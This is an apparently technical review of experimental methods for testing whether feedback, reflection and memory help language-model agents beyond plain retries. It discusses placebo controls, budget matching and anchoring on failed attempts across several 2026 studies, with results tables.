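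Some gains over plain retries remain when both methods get the same number of attempts or tokens. In *Rethinking Self-Repair in Code-as-Policy Agents*, Aphale and Singh (2026) had a model write programs for a simulated robot arm. After a failure, a fixed table supplied a short instruction, such as to grasp the object before lifting it. On 252 initial failures, five retries with these instructions recovered 85.3%, compared with 68.3% for plain retries. The lead was 15.9 points when each method had 2,000 tokens and 14.7 when each had 5,000. Looking up an instruction requires no extra model call, which helps when tokens are limited. In an earlier round of the study, retries with reflections written by the model recovered 56.0%, which was worse than plain retries, and used more output tokens.

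Which budget to match depends on what is scarce. If every attempt moves a physical robot or spends real money, attempts are the natural unit, while for a coding agent in a sandbox the limiting resource is usually tokens. It's best to choose in advance which budget to match and to report the others.

### VRL-Bench: six attempts at web tasks

*VRL-Bench*, from September 2026, is the most direct test of verbal memory against retrying. It uses MiniWoB, a set of small web-page tasks such as logging in or booking a flight, and WebShop, a simulated store where the agent has to buy a product that fits a request. Three models each had up to six attempts at each of 640 MiniWoB cases and 100 WebShop goals. All arms shared the first attempt, had the same interaction limits and stopped at the first success.

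Besides memory-free retry, the comparison includes Reflexion and two adapted methods. DC-Cu\* keeps a cheat sheet that a model rewrites after each failure, and ACE\* keeps a playbook to which a model only adds entries. The asterisks mark that these versions differ substantially from the original methods, which carry lessons from one task to the next. The adapted versions could learn only from failures within the current case, and their memory was wiped before the next one. The results therefore provide little evidence about how well the original methods work across tasks.

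The table gives success rates in percent for the first attempt and for six memory-free attempts, and then each method's difference from retry in percentage points, with 95% intervals.

| Environment and model | First attempt | Retry | Reflexion | DC-Cu\* | ACE\* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniWoB, DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 75.5 | 87.3 | +1.6 (−0.6 to +4.1) | −1.6 (−5.5 to +1.7) | +2.0 (+0.2 to +4.4) |
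| MiniWoB, GPT-5.4 nano | 61.7 | 82.5 | +3.4 (−0.3 to +8.1) | −0.9 (−3.1 to +1.7) | +2.0 (−0.9 to +5.5) |
| MiniWoB, GLM-4.7-FlashX | 62.3 | 82.5 | −1.3 (−3.3 to +0.8) | −3.3 (−6.3 to −0.3) | +0.2 (−1.7 to +2.2) |
| WebShop, DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 39 | 45 | +6 (0 to +12) | +1 (−6 to +8) | +14 (+7 to +22) |
| WebShop, GPT-5.4 nano | 28 | 39 | +16 (+8 to +25) | +6 (−2 to +14) | +11 (+2 to +20) |
| WebShop, GLM-4.7-FlashX | 33 | 50 | −4 (−12 to +4) | −11 (−19 to −3) | −5 (−13 to +3) |

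Every method beats retrying without memory in some rows and falls below it in others. In the bottom row, Reflexion raised GLM-4.7-FlashX from 33% to 46% on WebShop, but retrying without memory raised it to 50%. Without the retry arm, Reflexion's 13-point gain could have been mistaken for learning.

The negative differences are only weak evidence that memory does harm. Only six of the 18 intervals exclude zero, four in favour of memory and two against, and both of the negative ones belong to DC-Cu\*. Reflexion and ACE\* may never have been worse than retry. The intervals also account only for the choice of tasks, not for variation from running the models again, and they are not adjusted for the number of comparisons. The large gains on WebShop are still hard to dismiss on those grounds.

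On MiniWoB, each attempt used a new instance of the same kind of task, with different details on the page, so success within six attempts means solving at least one of six similar problems. On WebShop, the goal stayed the same across attempts.

Reflexion and retry had the same limits on attempts and interactions, but their token use was not matched. With GPT-5.4 nano on WebShop, Reflexion used about 78,500 tokens per goal and retry about 21,700. With 3.6 times the tokens, retry might have closed some of the 16-point gap, but probably not all of it, since five extra attempts had succeeded on only 11 of the 72 goals it had first failed.

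The same paper introduces VEX², which shows a model the record of failures and asks it to divide the remaining attempts among different approaches. VEX² scored 1.6 to 17 points above retry across all six settings, and the interval for the difference excludes zero in four of them. The researchers were testing their own method, and it used more tokens than retry in every setting. Still, the results suggest that records of failure contain useful information that the older methods often fail to use.

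### DecompGym: ten attempts at writing solvers

Cheng and colleagues reported a more favourable result for reflection in October 2026. Their agents wrote programs that used a prescribed method to solve 81 optimization problems of moderate size, such as where to place facilities or how to cut stock with little waste. A program had to run, give a valid answer within 1% of the best known value, and use the prescribed method, as judged by a language model.

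Twelve models made 972 first attempts, and 119 failed. Each failure then went down two paths of up to nine retries. Regeneration started afresh from the original task. In reflection, a separate call to the same model read the failed program, its output and the judge's explanation, and wrote advice for the next attempt, which also received the old program. This table counts the cases solved, out of 972:

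| Attempts allowed | Regeneration | Reflection | Lead | Lead if one disputed rule is waived |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 920 | 947 | 27 | 8 |
| 3 | 936 | 963 | 27 | 10 |
| 10 | 963 | 970 | 7 | 5 |

Reflection solved 94 of the 119 failed cases on the second attempt, and regeneration solved 67. By the tenth attempt, the totals were 117 and 110. Reflection's lead had to shrink because few unsolved cases remained in either arm. The measured benefit of reflection therefore depends on the attempt budget, and is large at two attempts but small at ten.

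The last column concerns a rule that a program may call its answer optimal only if it has proved that no better one exists. Claude Sonnet 5 made 92 of the 96 unproven claims. On one problem it repeated the mistake in all ten fresh attempts, but with the judge's explanation it fixed the mistake on its second attempt. Much of reflection's early advantage thus came from telling one model about one recurring mistake, which is a genuine but narrow use of feedback. The study has only one run per model, problem and path, and it can't separate the effect of the advice from the effect of seeing the old program.

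### When feedback should beat a fresh attempt

If each fresh attempt at a failed task has a constant chance p of solving it, and each attempt with feedback has a constant chance q, then after m retries feedback's lead in the chance of having solved the task is (1 − p)ᵐ − (1 − q)ᵐ. With p = 0.4 and q = 0.7, the lead is 30 percentage points after one retry, 27 after two and 8 after five, so more retries can substitute for feedback. With p = 0 and q = 0.3, the lead grows from 30 points to 51 and then 83 over the same numbers of retries. Feedback has a lasting advantage when fresh attempts keep failing for the same reason and the feedback supplies what the agent was missing.

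The evidence broadly fits this. In DecompGym, when the judge rejected a program's method and explained why, the next attempt with reflection succeeded in 41 of 44 cases. When the answer was not good enough and the only feedback was that it had to improve, the next attempt succeeded in 25 of 64. Olausson and colleagues found that feedback from a stronger model beat independent sampling at every budget they tried, and that replacing GPT-4's explanations of its errors with a human programmer's raised the share of successful repairs from 33.3% to 52.6%. They also noted that it is hard to predict when self-repair will help, because tasks that are easier to repair are also easier to solve from scratch.

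Sometimes the feedback contains general instructions that the agent could have had from the start. Aphale and Singh gave their robot programmer a fixed set of instructions on its first attempt at each of 700 new scenes. First-attempt success rose from 19.3% to 36.9%, and success within six attempts was 92.4%, compared with 89.6% when the programmer received instructions only after a failure. The prompts also differed in other wording, so the instructions may not explain the whole improvement. But if an agent does equally well with advice written beforehand, its results don't show that it learned from failing.

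Feedback can also outperform a plain retry by revealing the test used for scoring. Ye and colleagues scored repairs on the tests that exposed each bug, then ran the successful ones against each project's full test suite. Of the 71 successful retries given the failed transcript, 11 failed other tests that the correct fix passes, compared with 3 of the 54 successful plain retries. When only repairs without such failures count, the transcript's advantage over a plain retry falls from 9.4 points to 5.0, with an interval from −4.3 to +14.3.

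Feedback can also mislead the agent. The robot instructions told the agent to grasp objects at the centre, but one task required holding a nut by the rim. On that task, the instructions cut recovery from 97.5% to 82.5%. In a WebShop case that the researchers picked as an illustration, the agent bought the wrong kosher sea salt, then bought it again on all five remaining attempts with Reflexion's notes in its prompt.

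## Feedback without information

An agent that retries with feedback usually receives its failed attempt, a notice that the attempt failed, details of the failure, and sometimes advice on what to change. A comparison with memory-free retries measures the combined effect of these parts but can't show which of them matter. An experimenter can find out by adding the parts one at a time and including placebo feedback that contains no information about the error.

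### One part at a time

Verma (2026), in *Try Again, Don't Look Back*, took feedback apart in this way for small coding models. After a failure, the model received the original task again with one of four additions:

| Condition | What Verma added to the task | What the step from the row above isolates |
|---|---|---|
| Memory-free retry | Nothing | Another attempt, compared with no retry |
| Placebo | The failed program and a notice that it was incorrect | Seeing the failed attempt |
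| Feedback | The failed program and the real test output | The details of the failure |
| Reflection | The same as feedback, plus an instruction to diagnose the failure in writing first | Written reasoning about the failure |

Two of these steps change more than one thing. The placebo adds both a program and a notice, and real test output makes the prompt longer than the placebo does.

The tasks came from MBPP+, a set of 378 short Python problems. Verma used the 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameter versions of Qwen2.5-Coder, an open-weight model. Each model attempted every problem once. All four conditions then started from the same failures and allowed up to eight retries, stopping at the first success. The table gives the share of problems solved and, in brackets, the total output tokens in thousands.

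| Parameters | First attempt | Memory-free retry | Placebo | Feedback | Reflection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 56.6% | 74.9% (63) | 68.8% (90) | 68.8% (129) | 68.8% (345) |
| 3 billion | 59.8% | 77.8% (76) | 70.9% (89) | 73.5% (84) | 74.3% (284) |
| 7 billion | 70.9% | 82.0% (49) | 80.2% (59) | 81.0% (55) | 82.8% (122) |

The smallest model scored 6.1 points lower with feedback than with memory-free retries. Feedback raised its score by 12.2 points, from 56.6% to 68.8%, by fixing 46 of its 164 failures. Memory-free retries fixed 69 and raised the score by 18.3 points. Someone who compared feedback only with a single attempt could report the 12.2-point gain as the benefit of self-repair.

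The placebo scored the same 68.8% as real feedback, so adding the failed program to the prompt accounted for the whole 6.1-point loss, and the test output recovered none of it. With the 3-billion-parameter model, the placebo lowered the score by 6.9 points, and the test output may have recovered 2.6 of them. With the largest model, no condition differed significantly from a plain retry. Reflection solved three more problems but used 2.5 times as many tokens.

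Two flaws in the comparison make the result stronger. The conditions had equal numbers of retries but not equal numbers of tokens, and plain retries did best at the two smaller sizes despite using the fewest tokens. The feedback also quoted failing inputs from the tests that Verma used for scoring, which should have favoured feedback.

### Anchoring on a failed attempt

Verma attributes this to anchoring, in which a model that sees its failed program tends to edit that program when it should look for a different approach. When the failed program was in the prompt, between 33% and 68% of retries were nearly identical to the previous attempt, compared with 2% to 14% of memory-free retries. Reflection made successive attempts somewhat less alike and did at least as well as the placebo and plain feedback at every model size.

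Another possible explanation is that any extra code distracts a small model. Verma tested this by putting two solved programs for other problems into the prompt and found no significant effect. This counts against simple distraction, but Verma ran the test on single attempts, where a small harm has less chance to build up than over eight retries.

The penalty also appeared in two replications. The original models had compressed weights, so Verma reran the smallest one at full precision, and feedback again scored 6.3 points below plain retries. In DeepSeek-Coder, a model family from another company, the placebo scored 13.8 points below plain retries for the 1.3-billion-parameter model and 4.5 points below for the 6.7-billion-parameter model.

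Across all six configurations, the penalty shrank as the first-attempt score rose, with a correlation of 0.96. Verma attributes the penalty to committing to a bad first attempt, which does less harm as first attempts get better. But much of the trend arises because weaker models had more problems to retry. The weakest model failed 80% of the problems on its first attempt, and the strongest failed 29%. As a share of the problems each model first failed, the penalty is 14% to 18% in the four weakest configurations, 11% in the next and 7% in the strongest. Anchoring does seem to have less effect on the two best models, but two models are too few to show where the effect would reach zero.

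### A placebo with the same shape

A month earlier, İşcan (2026) had built a closer placebo in *Falsification, Not Exposure*. The study used 290 cases, each pairing a Python problem with one of three models of 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters. All the cases were hard, in that the model had already written eight programs and none had passed the public tests. Each arm made four new attempts and succeeded if one of them passed both the public tests and a further set that never appeared in a prompt.

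The real feedback listed up to six failed test cases, each with an input and the expected output. The placebo had the same failed program, failure notice, layout and number of bullet points, but each bullet was a generic statement such as "the result is deterministic for the same inputs". An automatic check confirmed that no placebo bullet contained the function's name or a value from the tests. Prompts averaged 1,483 characters with the real feedback and 1,476 with the placebo.

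| Added to the task | Cases solved, out of 290 |
|---|---|
| Nothing (memory-free retry) | 26 |
| Failure notice only | 23 |
| Failed program and notice | 8 |
| Failed program, notice and generic bullets (placebo) | 11 |
| Failed program, notice and failed test cases | 26 |
| Failed test cases only | 15 |

İşcan compared the arms through their discordant pairs, the cases that one arm solves and the other does not. Of the 29 discordant pairs between real test cases and the placebo, 22 favoured the real test cases and 7 favoured the placebo, a net lead of 15. If the content of the bullets made no difference, each pair would be equally likely to go either way, and a split at least this favourable to the real test cases would occur about 0.4% of the time. The lead is good evidence that the models used the information.

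Even so, the full feedback only tied with memory-free retries, at 26 cases each. Each arm solved 20 cases that the other did not, but this does not show that feedback helps solve different problems. Two batches of plain retries might also solve largely different cases, because each attempt at such hard problems rarely succeeds.

In a follow-up, İşcan added an arm with only the failure notice, which helps to interpret Verma's placebo. The notice alone made no detectable difference, while adding the failed program to it cut the number of solved cases from 23 to 8, so the program probably causes most of the harm. İşcan does not attribute the harm to the code itself, because the program also makes the prompt much longer, and suggests a control with irrelevant code of the same length. On this evidence, the test cases mainly offset the harm from the failed program.

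### Why the verdicts on content differ

İşcan and Verma both found that including a failed program in the prompt hurts small models, and neither found that full feedback beats retries with no memory of earlier attempts. They disagree about whether the details of the failure help. İşcan found that real test cases beat the placebo, while Verma found no significant difference and concluded that the content adds nothing measurable.

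Verma's and İşcan's results differ less than their conclusions do. In Verma's six configurations, feedback scored 0 to 2.6 points above the placebo, which is 0% to 6.5% of the problems that each model had first failed. İşcan's lead of 15 cases in 290 is 5.2%. Verma's results are therefore compatible with the feedback's content having a small benefit that the experiment could not distinguish from chance.

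The choice of tasks could explain some of the remaining difference. Verma retried every problem that the model had failed once, including many that it would soon have solved anyway, and on those problems the details of an error can make little difference. İşcan had removed most such problems in advance. But when İşcan later tested 69 cases in which an earlier program had already passed at least a third of the public tests, real test cases beat the placebo by only one case. This casts doubt on the content effect, because these were the cases in which feedback had looked most useful. In a separate sample of 60 cases, the placebo did better in three of the four discordant pairs, which are too few to support a conclusion.

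The placebos also differ. Verma's is shorter than the real feedback, so if longer prompts hurt small models, that harm would hide some of the benefit of the test output. İşcan's generic bullets remove this problem. But İşcan's experiment also includes an arm very similar to Verma's placebo, in which the model sees the failed program with only a notice. That arm solved 8 cases, fewer than the 11 solved with generic bullets, so using Verma's kind of placebo would not have made İşcan's effect disappear. The difference in the content of the real feedback may matter more. İşcan's messages could list six failed cases but left out what the program had returned, which Verma's included.

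Model size is a weaker explanation. İşcan tested models of up to 1.5 billion parameters and Verma tested models of at least 1.3 billion, but both ran the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Coder on MBPP+. Real test cases tied with the placebo in Verma's results and beat it in İşcan's by 4 cases in 47, a difference that could easily be luck.

One experiment could settle the question by giving the same models both kinds of placebo and both kinds of test output, on failures that range from easy to hard. If real content does better in 60% of the discordant pairs, the experiment would need about 190 such pairs for an 80% chance of detecting the effect. İşcan's comparison produced one discordant pair for every ten cases, so at that rate the experiment would need about 1,900 cases.

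İşcan's next experiment, reported in *Form, Not Content?* (2026), was much smaller. It tested 1.5-billion-parameter models on 40 hard cases, and they solved 12 with the placebo and 10 with real error information. This doesn't overturn the earlier result, because the sample was small, a program that learned during the run chose how to present the errors, and only the public tests counted towards success.

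### Matching form, length, position and wording

A placebo can fail by removing too much. In a pilot for the 40-case experiment, İşcan's placebo replaced the error information with neutral text, but it also replaced the task with a generic prompt and an invented function name. Any real feedback would have beaten it, since the model no longer had the task description. İşcan noticed the fault before the main run and restored the task.

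Length and position also need checking. *Feedback That Backfires* (Gumaan, 2026) checked both in six models of 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters, mostly on simulated office tasks in which an agent calls tools such as a calendar or a contact list. The experiment measured how likely the model was to repeat a failed call exactly, which is a more direct measure than success. With four candidate calls to choose from, this probability rose from 6% before the attempt to 54% once the transcript contained the failed call and its error message.

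To test whether the call or the error message caused the effect, Gumaan replaced the message with a neutral acknowledgement that the system had recorded the call. About 83% of the effect remained, so most of it came from the presence of the call. The conclusion held when Gumaan padded the acknowledgement to the length of an error message with meaningless identifiers. Moving the failed call earlier in the transcript reduced the effect only slightly, so the model was not simply copying whatever came last.

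Gumaan then built a placebo from a different failure. The transcript contained another wrong call and its real error message, but not the call whose probability Gumaan measured. This placebo closely matches the form of real feedback, and it tests whether any failure in the transcript makes any plausible call more likely. The log-probability of the measured call was 13.7 nats lower with the placebo than with the real record, where each nat is a factor of about 2.7. That difference was most of the effect, so the exact wording of the failed call matters a great deal.

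However, the two wrong calls share most of their wording, because Gumaan made both by altering the same correct call. A model that copies from the placebo will therefore also raise the probability of the call that Gumaan measured. This makes the difference between the arms too small, so Gumaan treats 13.7 nats as a lower bound on the effect of the exact wording.

A failure from an unrelated call would leak less information, as Gumaan suggests, but it would differ from the real feedback in topic and in the tools involved. An experimenter could use several placebos that share different amounts of wording with the target and check whether the measured effect grows as the overlap falls. İşcan's 40-case experiment included an unrelated placebo, with plausible error messages from another task.

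Even an empty retry can be a bad control if it lacks randomness. Gumaan ran a 0.5-billion-parameter model on 24 whole tasks, with the model always choosing its most likely next token. With the usual transcript, 31% of its failed calls were exact repeats of an earlier failure. When Gumaan deleted each failed call from the transcript, the figure rose to 80%. Verma encountered the same problem while building the experiment and added randomness to the retries in every condition.

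An agent can also repeat failed calls less often without solving more tasks. In Gumaan's 24 tasks, blocking the model from writing a failed call again cut exact repeats to 8% but left the success rate at 42%. A standing instruction not to repeat failed calls did not clearly reduce repetition, yet success rose to 58%. The gain was only four tasks, but the instruction contained no information about any particular error. An experimenter who added such an instruction only to the feedback arm could wrongly credit the gain to the feedback.

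### Evidence from larger models

The largest model in these experiments has 7 billion parameters, and it already did almost equally well with feedback and with plain retries. Anchoring may do little harm to the far larger models that run most commercial agents. Several 2026 papers test parts of this question on such models, but none tests a frontier model under all four of Verma's conditions.

In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave models hard competition-mathematics problems, either alone or with a wrong solution that the models were told to check first. Across four sets of problems, the wrong solution lowered GPT-5's average score from 86% to 83% and that of the open-weight GPT-OSS-20B from 51% to 18%. Gemini 3 Pro lost about 2 points, but half of its published scores are identical to Gemini 2.5 Pro's, which may be an error in the table. The small drops for the strongest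 models were measured on only 60 problems. The wrong solutions came from other models, so the experiment does not test whether models anchor on their own attempts.

A much larger loss appears when nothing in the prompt marks the earlier answer as wrong, so the model has some reason to stand by it. *Pigeonholing* (Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues, 2026) reports that performance fell by 38% on mathematics and 40% on coding when the conversation contained earlier mistakes, in tests of Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4.1. These figures probably overstate the harm that a failed attempt does in a repair loop, because ordinary feedback, and even Verma's placebo, includes a notice of failure.

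More recent models do very well when the feedback is complete and correct. In *Exact Feedback Is Not Control*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked 19 models to write text that met exact requirements, such as a word count, and listed every remaining violation after each of up to eight revisions. GPT-5.6 Sol met all the requirements in 99.8% of cases and Claude Opus 5 in 99.0%, compared with an average of 39% for the 12 models run locally. But every model in this comparison received the real feedback, so the scores don't show how much of the success came from the feedback's content.

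Jiang and colleagues also found a limit to how much anchoring explains. When two models of 8 and 9 billion parameters began to repeat themselves, the researchers deleted the earlier conversation but kept the current draft and its feedback. The models became 42 and 49 points more likely to write something new on the next revision, but their final success rates rose by only 11 and 5 points.

The bug-repair study by Ye, Zhou and colleagues is the closest comparison to Verma's among larger models. In that study, the transcript had an uncertain 9.4-point advantage over a plain retry, whereas Verma found the opposite in small models. The study had no placebo containing the failed attempt without its details, so the 9.4 points could combine the harm of anchoring with the benefit of information. Separating the two effects in a frontier model would require harder tasks than MBPP+, because Verma's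 7-billion-parameter model already solved 82% of those problems with plain retries.

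## Irrelevant memories of the same size

A memory bank carries notes from one task to the next, and researchers usually test it against the same agent with an empty memory. This control is weak because emptying the memory removes more than the information in the notes. A full memory also adds length, a note-like layout, an implied instruction to follow past experience, and a search step that may involve extra model calls. If the prompt has a fixed size, the notes also displace other text. A placebo memory keeps as many of these side effects as possible.

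### Four substitutes for a real memory

Suppose a coding agent has stored the note "Set TEST_DB before running the payment tests; otherwise they all fail." An experimenter could replace it in several ways:

| Control | What the agent sees instead | What stays the same | What disappears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral starting memory | The usual heading and instructions, with no learned notes | The surrounding program, the search step and the instructions | All learned content, and often much of the length |
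| Irrelevant text of the same length | A note about formatting slides | Length, position and layout | Any connection to the task |
| Real note from the wrong task | "Convert invoice dates to UTC before comparing them; otherwise some will differ." | Length, layout, style and any advice that applies to most tasks | The match between note and task |
| Shuffled contents | "Set LOG_LEVEL before running the payment tests; otherwise they all fail." | Length, layout and vocabulary | The correct links between facts |

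Shuffling is the riskiest of these controls. The altered note is still readable and on topic but false, so an agent that trusts it will do worse than an agent with no note. Scrambling the word order avoids false advice but produces text that doesn't look like a real memory.

These controls also answer different questions. Let B be the score with nothing added, P the score with irrelevant text, W the score with real notes from the wrong tasks, and T the score with the real memory. Then

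T − B = (T − W) + (W − P) + (P − B)

If neighbouring arms differ only in the intended way, T − W is the benefit of matching notes to tasks, W − P is the benefit of general advice, and P − B is the effect of the extra text. Suppose B is 50%, P is 48%, W is 55% and T is 56%. An experimenter who ran only W and T would find a gain of 1 point and might call the memory useless, even though its general advice adds 7 points.

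### A memory with nothing learned in it

In *Recursive Experiential-Working Memory Evolution for Long-Horizon Agent Harnesses*, Yu, Wu and colleagues (2026) used a neutral starting memory to test their system, Recuris. Recuris combines a store of skills with a working memory that tracks progress on the current task, and it revises both after failures. The researchers ran four models on simulated customer-service requests, such as refunds and exchanges. Each model worked alone, then in Recuris with the neutral memory, and then in Recuris with the revised memory.

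Only GPT-OSS-20B clearly benefited. It succeeded in 45.4% of attempts without a memory, 50.6% with the neutral memory and about 60.8% with the revised one. For the other three models, the neutral memory changed the score by less than a point, and the learned content added at most 2 points, which was within the noise.

Yu and colleagues conclude that the system around the memory contributes nothing measurable. But for GPT-OSS-20B, the neutral memory's 5.2-point gain has a 95% interval from −1.2 to +11.6, so it could be zero or most of the total 15.4-point gain. They also did not run the control on the two models with the paper's headline gains on this benchmark, GPT-5.6 Sol (17.8 points) and Claude Opus 5 (15.6 points).

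Another comparison in the same paper suggests that parts other than stored skills can matter a great deal. The success rate was 58% for the agent alone, 82% with only the working memory added, and 84% with the full system. Keeping track of the current task seems to have produced nearly all of that gain, although Recuris may have used past failures to improve that tracking.

### Skills chosen by keyword search

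A neutral memory does not control for the length of the notes. *SkillCenter* (Sha, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) used irrelevant text to control for length when testing a library of 216,938 skills. Four models attempted programming and data-processing tasks, each with a hidden script that checked the answer. Each model worked with no skills, with the three skills whose titles best matched the task's keywords, and with three irrelevant skills of matched length. The models answered in a single step, so the experiment tested whether they could use a skill they had read, not how a full agent would behave.

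The numbers in brackets are tasks gained minus tasks lost, compared with no skills:

| Model | Tasks | No skills | Keyword-matched skills | Irrelevant skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 454 | 96% | 96% (+1) | 96% (+1) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1,979 | 87% | 83% (−77) | 84% (−57) |
| GPT-5 mini | 499 | 93% | 91% (−9) | 91% (−7) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 500 | 93% | 92% (−4) | 93% (0) |

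Keyword-matched skills never beat irrelevant ones. They clearly lowered Haiku's score, but the irrelevant skills caused a loss about three quarters as large, so most of the harm probably came from having any extra text in the prompt. Without this placebo arm, the obvious explanation would have been that the matched skills contained bad advice.

This is weak evidence against skills in general. The models already passed 87% to 96% of the tasks, which left few failures for a skill to fix. The search was also poor because it looked only at titles. In a later test, it returned guides to unrelated software even though the library contained the right research protocol. The keyword arm may therefore have been close to a second placebo.

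To test how much the right skill helps, Sha and colleagues also wrote 260 small tasks that depended on invented conventions, such as a made-up checksum, and ran each model on some or most of them. Every model scored 0% with no skills, with irrelevant skills and with keyword-matched skills. When the prompt contained the one skill that explained the convention, Haiku solved 72% of its tasks and the other models solved 98% to 100%. Another 18 tasks asked for details found in real skills from the library, such as the dose of a reagent in a particular study. The models again scored 0% in the first three conditions, and 61% to 78% with the right skill.

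Placebo harm can't explain these gaps, because irrelevant text cannot lower a score that is already zero. The gaps also show that the models could read and apply a skill. But these tasks were the most favourable case for memory, because the skill supplied a specific piece of information that the model lacked. Sha and colleagues did not test hand-picked skills on the ordinary tasks, where a well-chosen skill might still help.

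### Rules from the wrong patient

An irrelevant skill can differ from a useful one in style and quality as well as topic. *MEDEVOEVAL* (Zhang, 2026) avoided this problem by drawing both the real rules and the placebo rules from the same memory bank. The agent, built on Qwen-Turbo, acts as a doctor who questions a simulated patient, orders examinations and gives a diagnosis and a treatment plan. After each case, another model may add short rules to the memory bank. On each later case, the agent sees the three rules that best match it.

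In the main experiment, on 200 held-out cases, the agent with memory took 0.9 fewer turns per case than the agent without it. It also scored higher on a measure that combines clinical quality with cost. That comparison had no placebo, so Zhang ran another on 100 cases. The memory bank stayed frozen, and the agent saw either relevant rules or rules that did not match the case. Both arms had the same number of rules and the same policy for shortening them.

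| Measure | Mismatched rules | Relevant rules | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical score, from 0 to 1 | 0.330 | 0.393 | +0.062 (−0.006 to +0.131) |
| Correct diagnoses | 25% | 30% | +5 points (−5 to +15) |
| Turns per case | 6.64 | 5.94 | −0.70 (−1.24 to −0.16) |
| Examinations per case | 1.22 | 1.50 | +0.28 (+0.13 to +0.43) |

Results on all the measures of clinical quality were better with the relevant rules. But Zhang compared nine measures, which made it more likely that at least one would differ by chance. After correction for multiple comparisons, only the number of examinations differed significantly, and extra examinations are a drawback. Neither relevant nor mismatched rules differed significantly from no memory on any of the nine measures.

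The experiment was too small to show that relevance doesn't matter. In the main experiment, memory raised the clinical score by 0.049, and the interval for the difference between relevant and mismatched rules runs from just below zero to more than twice that gain. By a rough calculation, Zhang would have needed about 400 cases for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.049.

The placebo may also have contained useful advice. For example, a rule about asking what medication a patient takes before ordering tests would help in most cases, whichever patient it came from. Another arm with irrelevant text of the same length would show how much the agent gained from such general advice.

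### One memory, different questions

Yang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *What Is This Memory Useful For?*, kept the memories the same and changed the questions. Each memory was a record of one web page visit by an earlier agent. A model answered questions in a single call, with and without a given memory. Both prompts also contained the same filler, four unrelated page visits of 1,500 to 5,000 tokens each. The no-memory prompt therefore looked like it contained memories too, but it was still one memory shorter than the other prompt.

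The researchers paired each of 60 memories with questions whose answers it contained, with similar questions that it did not appear to answer, and with random questions about the same domain:

| Questions | Correct without the memory | Average change when the memory is added |
|---|---|---|
| Memory contains the answer | 11.5% | +35 points |
| Similar question, no answer detected (matched control) | 14.4% | +3 points |
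| Random question | 20.5% | +6 points |

Yang and colleagues then compared the first two groups within each memory and averaged the results. The gain was 33 percentage points higher on answer-bearing questions than on matched controls, with an interval from 21 to 46. Length and writing style can't easily explain this difference, because both groups use the same 60 memories.

As a positive control, the researchers tested whether the model could find things in such a long prompt by planting a unique code in the memory and asking for it. The model returned the code in all 22 cases where they had planted it and in none of the 17 where they had not. But a unique code is much easier to spot than ordinary evidence. The model still got 54% of questions wrong when the memory contained the real answer.

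Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they ran no placebo arm with irrelevant text of the same length. They therefore can't tell, for a single question, whether the memory's content changed the answer or any added text would have. Just moving the memory elsewhere in the prompt changed the verdict (helped, hurt or no change) for about 10% of pairs.

The random questions give a rough upper limit on this kind of disturbance. Adding a memory corrected 11.8% of the answers that were wrong without it and spoiled 14.5% of those that were right. About 80% had been wrong, so the net gain was 6 points. Part of that gain came from memories that contained the answer. But a model that is usually wrong has more wrong answers to correct than right ones to spoil when its answers change at random, so even a memory system that delivers the wrong notes can appear to help.

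A follow-up experiment came close to providing the missing placebo by padding the no-memory prompt with more unrelated page visits until it was as long as the prompt with the full memory. On answer-bearing questions, the full memory gained 35 points (23 to 49). Summaries of the same page visits, padded to the same total length, gained only 4 points. Extra length therefore does not explain the benefit of the full memories, and the summaries probably did worse because they often left out the answer.

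These results are about recalling facts. On two coding benchmarks, Yang and colleagues found no measurable effect even from full memories.

### Placebos that do harm

Irrelevant text can make an agent perform worse, as it did for Claude Haiku. In that case, a real memory that doesn't help can outperform the placebo because it distracts the agent less.

*Selection, Recombination, or a Fresh Solve?* (Farmanfarmaian, 2026) found a large effect of this kind in mathematics. A small open-weight model, Qwen3-4B, read four earlier solutions to a competition problem and then gave its own answer. The study included 220 sets where all four solutions were wrong. In the placebo arm, these were replaced with solutions to other problems, as close in length as available. In a third arm, the model solved the problem with no earlier solutions in the prompt.

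The model was right 29.1% of the time with no solutions to read, 17.3% with wrong solutions to the same problem and 12.7% with off-topic solutions. Reading the wrong solutions therefore lowered its accuracy by about 12 points, and reading the off-topic ones lowered it by about 16. Without the no-solution baseline, the results might suggest that even wrong solutions contain useful steps. The evidence for that would be weak anyway, because the interval for the difference between the other two conditions runs from −1.8 to +11.8 points.

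The off-topic solutions affected the model's performance, partly because it seems to have treated them as relevant. Of its 192 wrong answers in the placebo arm, 104 matched an answer from one of the off-topic solutions. Reading solutions may also shorten the model's own reasoning. It wrote about 1,700 tokens on average after reading solutions to the same problem, compared with 8,300 when it started from scratch.

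Liu (2026) found in *What Does Context Compression Cost an Agent?* that a placebo can also waste an agent's effort without clearly changing its success rate. The agent had 24 turns to complete ten linked tasks in a simulated project. To save space, the program deleted older turns and inserted a short digest of facts from them. The placebo digest had the same format, position and size, and kept the facts about past failures. But it replaced the facts the agent could look up again, such as which tasks depended on which, with invented ones about nonexistent tasks and resources.

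Liu counted how often the agent looked up the state of the project. Fewer calls are better:

| Model | No digest | Placebo digest | Real digest |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | about 27 | 31.9 | 20.4 |
| GPT-5.5 | 29.6 | 27.4 | 20.1 |

DeepSeek made 57% more calls with the placebo than with the real digest, a gap of 11.5 calls, and the increase appeared in all 20 pairs of runs. Compared with no digest, the real digest saved between 6 and 7 calls and the placebo added about 5. More than two fifths of the real digest's apparent benefit therefore came from the calls the placebo added. The agent completed 81% of tasks with the placebo and 75% with the real digest, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

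The invented facts were false as well as irrelevant, so the agent may have made extra calls to check them. The digest also shared a token budget with the most recent turns, so a useless digest left less room for them. When Liu cut the digest from about 209 tokens to 77, DeepSeek made about the same number of calls with real and invented facts.

GPT-5.5 made slightly fewer calls with the placebo than with no digest. Comparing the real digest with the placebo therefore overstated its value for the other model and, if anything, understated it for GPT-5.5. Experimenters can't assume that a placebo that is harmless for one model will be harmless for another.

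### Why an experiment needs both controls

With a placebo arm and a no-memory arm, the total effect of a memory splits into two parts:

T − B = (T − P) + (P − B)

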